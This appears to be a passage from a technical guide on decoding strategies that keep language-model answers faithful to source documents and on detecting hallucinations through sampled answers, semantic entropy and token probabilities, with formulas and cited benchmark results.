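On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that sampling had answered correctly. At twice the strength, it scored 7.7 points lower than sampling on those passages. Since most documents are ordinary, a developer could easily lose more than they gain by using the method.

At each token, AdaCAD sets a to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the source, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. This protects ordinary answers, but it can make a too small. In the chief executive example, the divergence is about 0.13, below the 0.2 needed to change the answer.

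Lee and colleagues' own method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes two separate comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with one from a different question. The score for each token is:

score = log p + 1.0 × (log p − log p with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (log p − log p with the other passage)

The reasoning is that the instruction matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree. If they agree, both instructions lead to the same answer, so amplifying the difference does little damage. The researchers found that the instruction's typical effect was 59% smaller on original passages than on altered ones, while the passage's effect was 31% smaller.

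The method also helped a little with abstention. When passages lacked the answer and the prompt asked for the reply "unknown", the share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%. All these runs used random sampling because Qwen3's documentation advises against greedy decoding, so they do not show how much the method would help at temperature zero.

All of these methods also make a model more likely to repeat a source's mistakes, whereas the warning prompts tested by Omar and colleagues make this less likely. Repeating the source, including its mistakes, suits data extraction but not medical advice.

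### Choosing between documents that disagree

Comparing a model's predictions with and without the source helps little when the retrieved documents contradict each other and the model has no stored information about the subject. For this case, Li and colleagues designed dual-confidence contrastive decoding, which compares the documents with one another.

Before the answer begins, the model reads each document separately and judges whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes" is the document's first confidence value. The second, which the software recomputes at every token, is high when the model is sure how to continue the answer from that document alone. The software adds the two values and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals:

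score = logit with all documents + e × (logit with the best document − logit with the worst document)

Here e is the gap between the two totals, capped at 1. The table gives accuracy on the researchers' 568 questions about invented company facts. Every method used greedy decoding.

| Model | Documents | Ordinary greedy | Context-aware | Dual-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5 | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
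| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 5 | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 10 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 10.6% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 10 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The method improved on greedy decoding in every row, but even in the best case roughly four out of five answers were wrong. It never gained more than 1.7 points on four standard question sets where retrieved passages rarely conflict (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and RetrievalQA). The comparison also used a weak form of context-aware decoding, with a = 0.2, whereas Shi and colleagues had used 0.5 or 1.

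Most of the benefit came from judging the documents. With that judgment alone, Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy with five documents was 16.9%, as good as with the full method. When the researchers dropped the judgment and relied on confidence about the next token, accuracy fell to 10.4%, below ordinary greedy decoding. A model can be just as confident about the next token when it reads an outdated report as when it reads a current one. A developer might get some of the benefit of judging the documents by asking a model to screen them before it answers, although the model couldn't then use any document it wrongly discarded.

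The test documents may make this judgment easier than in practice. In the sets of ten, at least 69% of the outdated documents contained their own date, and none of the correct ones did. A model could respond to that difference, which would not exist in a real company's files.

Contrastive methods need the logits for the whole vocabulary, so they work only with models that developers run themselves. They also need extra computation, some much more than others. With ten documents per question, Qwen3.5-2B took about 14 minutes to answer all the company questions with ordinary decoding, 16 with context-aware decoding and its relatives, and 35 with the dual-confidence method, which continues the answer from each document separately.

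### Changing the randomness within a text

A writer may want varied wording but reliable facts. Two older methods try to provide both by changing the randomness from token to token.

Factual-nucleus sampling comes from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022). It starts each sentence with an ordinary top-p value and reduces it with every token, down to a minimum:

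p at token t = max(minimum, starting p × decay^(t − 1))

With a starting value of 0.9, a decay of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.3, top-p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. The idea is that a sentence can begin in many ways, but its beginning limits how it can truthfully end. The method produced fewer wrong names than ordinary top-p sampling and less repetition than greedy decoding. However, the models continued prompts from memory, so the test measured factual accuracy, not grounding. The rule also depends only on a token's position, so it would protect the year in "The tenancy began in 2019" better than in "In 2019 the tenancy began".

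*KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling* (Chang, Reitter and colleagues, 2023) lowers the temperature where the source most changes the next-token probabilities. Like context-aware decoding, it computes these probabilities with and without the source. In an answer about a lease, the temperature stays high for the word "the", which is about equally likely with or without the document, and drops for the year, which depends heavily on the document. In conversational question answering and summarization, this method gave a better balance between variety and support from the source than ordinary top-k or top-p sampling.

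Neither method changes which token ranks first. In the chief executive example, the KL-guided method would detect that the press release matters, lower the temperature and make the predecessor's name even more likely. AdaCAD uses a similar measurement to change the scores themselves, which can sometimes correct the name. The sampler by Troshin and colleagues, which switches to greedy decoding at risky tokens, has the same limitation as the two older methods. All three are useful when variety is valuable in itself, but someone who only wants the date in a lease has no reason to prefer them to temperature zero.

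### What several answers can reveal

Random sampling can also help detect errors. If a model gives three different amounts for a pet deposit in three attempts, it is probably guessing. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) applies this idea by generating several more answers to the same question and checking whether they support the original one.

Semantic entropy, developed by Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues, groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "€300" and "The deposit is €300" count as the same answer. It then measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

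semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group k) × log(share of answers in group k)

Suppose five of ten answers give €300, three say the lease does not mention a deposit, and two give €200. The semantic entropy is then 1.03, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

At temperature zero, repeated answers are nearly always the same, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the check can't show whether the model is certain or almost undecided. The table shows how often six sampled answers would all match the greedy one if only two answers were possible.

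| Probability of the greedy answer at T = 1 | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 70% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 98% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 99.9% | 94% | 76% |

If a model gives an invented deposit amount a probability of 55%, six samples at T = 1 would nearly always disagree, which would expose the problem. Greedy decoding would present the same amount without any sign of doubt. But if training has raised that probability to 99%, all six samples will usually repeat the amount even though the source doesn't support it, so agreement shows only that an answer is stable.

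Semantic entropy can miss many hallucinations. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) generated ten answers per question at T = 1 for seven sets of questions and documents. Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers fall into a single group. Among the questions that led to hallucinations, this happened on between 39% (for ambiguous trivia questions) and 99% (for summaries of financial texts).

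The 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same mistake. The researchers grouped answers by overall text similarity, and two summaries that differ only in one revenue figure are very similar. Comparing the figures individually would reveal disagreements that this method misses.

Disagreement can also be harmless. One of the trivia questions is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number varies by jurisdiction.

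### Higher temperatures do not reliably improve detection

The check needs varied answers. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures generally made answers more varied but did not consistently improve detection.

The detection score is the chance that a wrong answer is rated riskier than a right one, so guessing would give 50%. The strongest detectors, which combine disagreement with token probabilities and learn from labelled examples, scored 70.0% on the ambiguous trivia at T = 0.5 but 46.1% at T = 1.2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the score rose from 63.4% to 70.6% over the same temperature change. Each set had only about 200 questions, so chance may explain part of these changes.

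The table suggests why more randomness doesn't always help. Randomness affects right and wrong answers alike. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 exposes more errors that the model rated at 95%, but it also causes more false alarms about correct answers with the same rating.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal attention patterns instead of comparing several answers. On trivia questions, all their detectors became more accurate as the temperature rose, even though every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But raising the temperature also changed the answers being tested. Errors caused by random sampling may be easier to detect than those made in greedy decoding, and the model would not have made them at temperature zero.

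### Answering greedily and sampling to check

A system can use both greedy decoding and random sampling. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors by having the model write its main answer greedily and then generate six more at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9. A product could show the greedy answer if the samples agree with it, and otherwise abstain or ask a person to check.

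If a correct answer has a probability of 80%, the table shows that requiring all six to agree would reject it about three times in four. A developer could instead accept four matches out of six, but would need labelled examples from similar documents to choose the threshold well.

The model now writes seven answers instead of one. If the source is 32,000 tokens long and each answer is 50, the six sampled answers add only 300 output tokens, but a system that rereads the source for each one must process another 192,000 input tokens. Storing and reusing the model's computations on the source avoids most of that extra processing.

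A check that takes less computation uses the token probabilities of a single answer. Moslonka and colleagues point out that OpenAI's service and vLLM, a common program for running models, calculate these from the original logits, whatever the temperature. If the service returns probabilities, a user can therefore still see that the model gave the year in its greedy answer a probability of only 55%.

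In the test, four models answered 50 questions about an 81-page annual report, both with and without the relevant pages. A score based on the average uncertainty per token distinguished the two kinds of answer with 73% to 91% accuracy, on the same scale as above. SelfCheckGPT with ten samples reached 64% to 80%. It also took at least 10 seconds per answer, while the uncertainty score took less than a thousandth of a second after the answer was generated.

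Averaging word probabilities over a whole answer can hide one doubtful word, so Qiao and colleagues look for the pair of neighbouring words with the lowest average probability. On several question sets, this method matched or beat methods that need six extra answers. But it scored only 58.7% on 899 responses, including summaries and descriptions of data, in which people had marked the hallucinations. Noticing a missing page is evidently easier than finding one unsupported detail in an otherwise sound response.

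Neither kind of check compares the answer with the source, so both can miss a confident error. If the answer is 2018 and the year in the lease is 2019, searching the lease for "2018" could catch the error. Checking longer text requires a scorer that takes the document as input, like the one Wan and colleagues used to rerank summaries.
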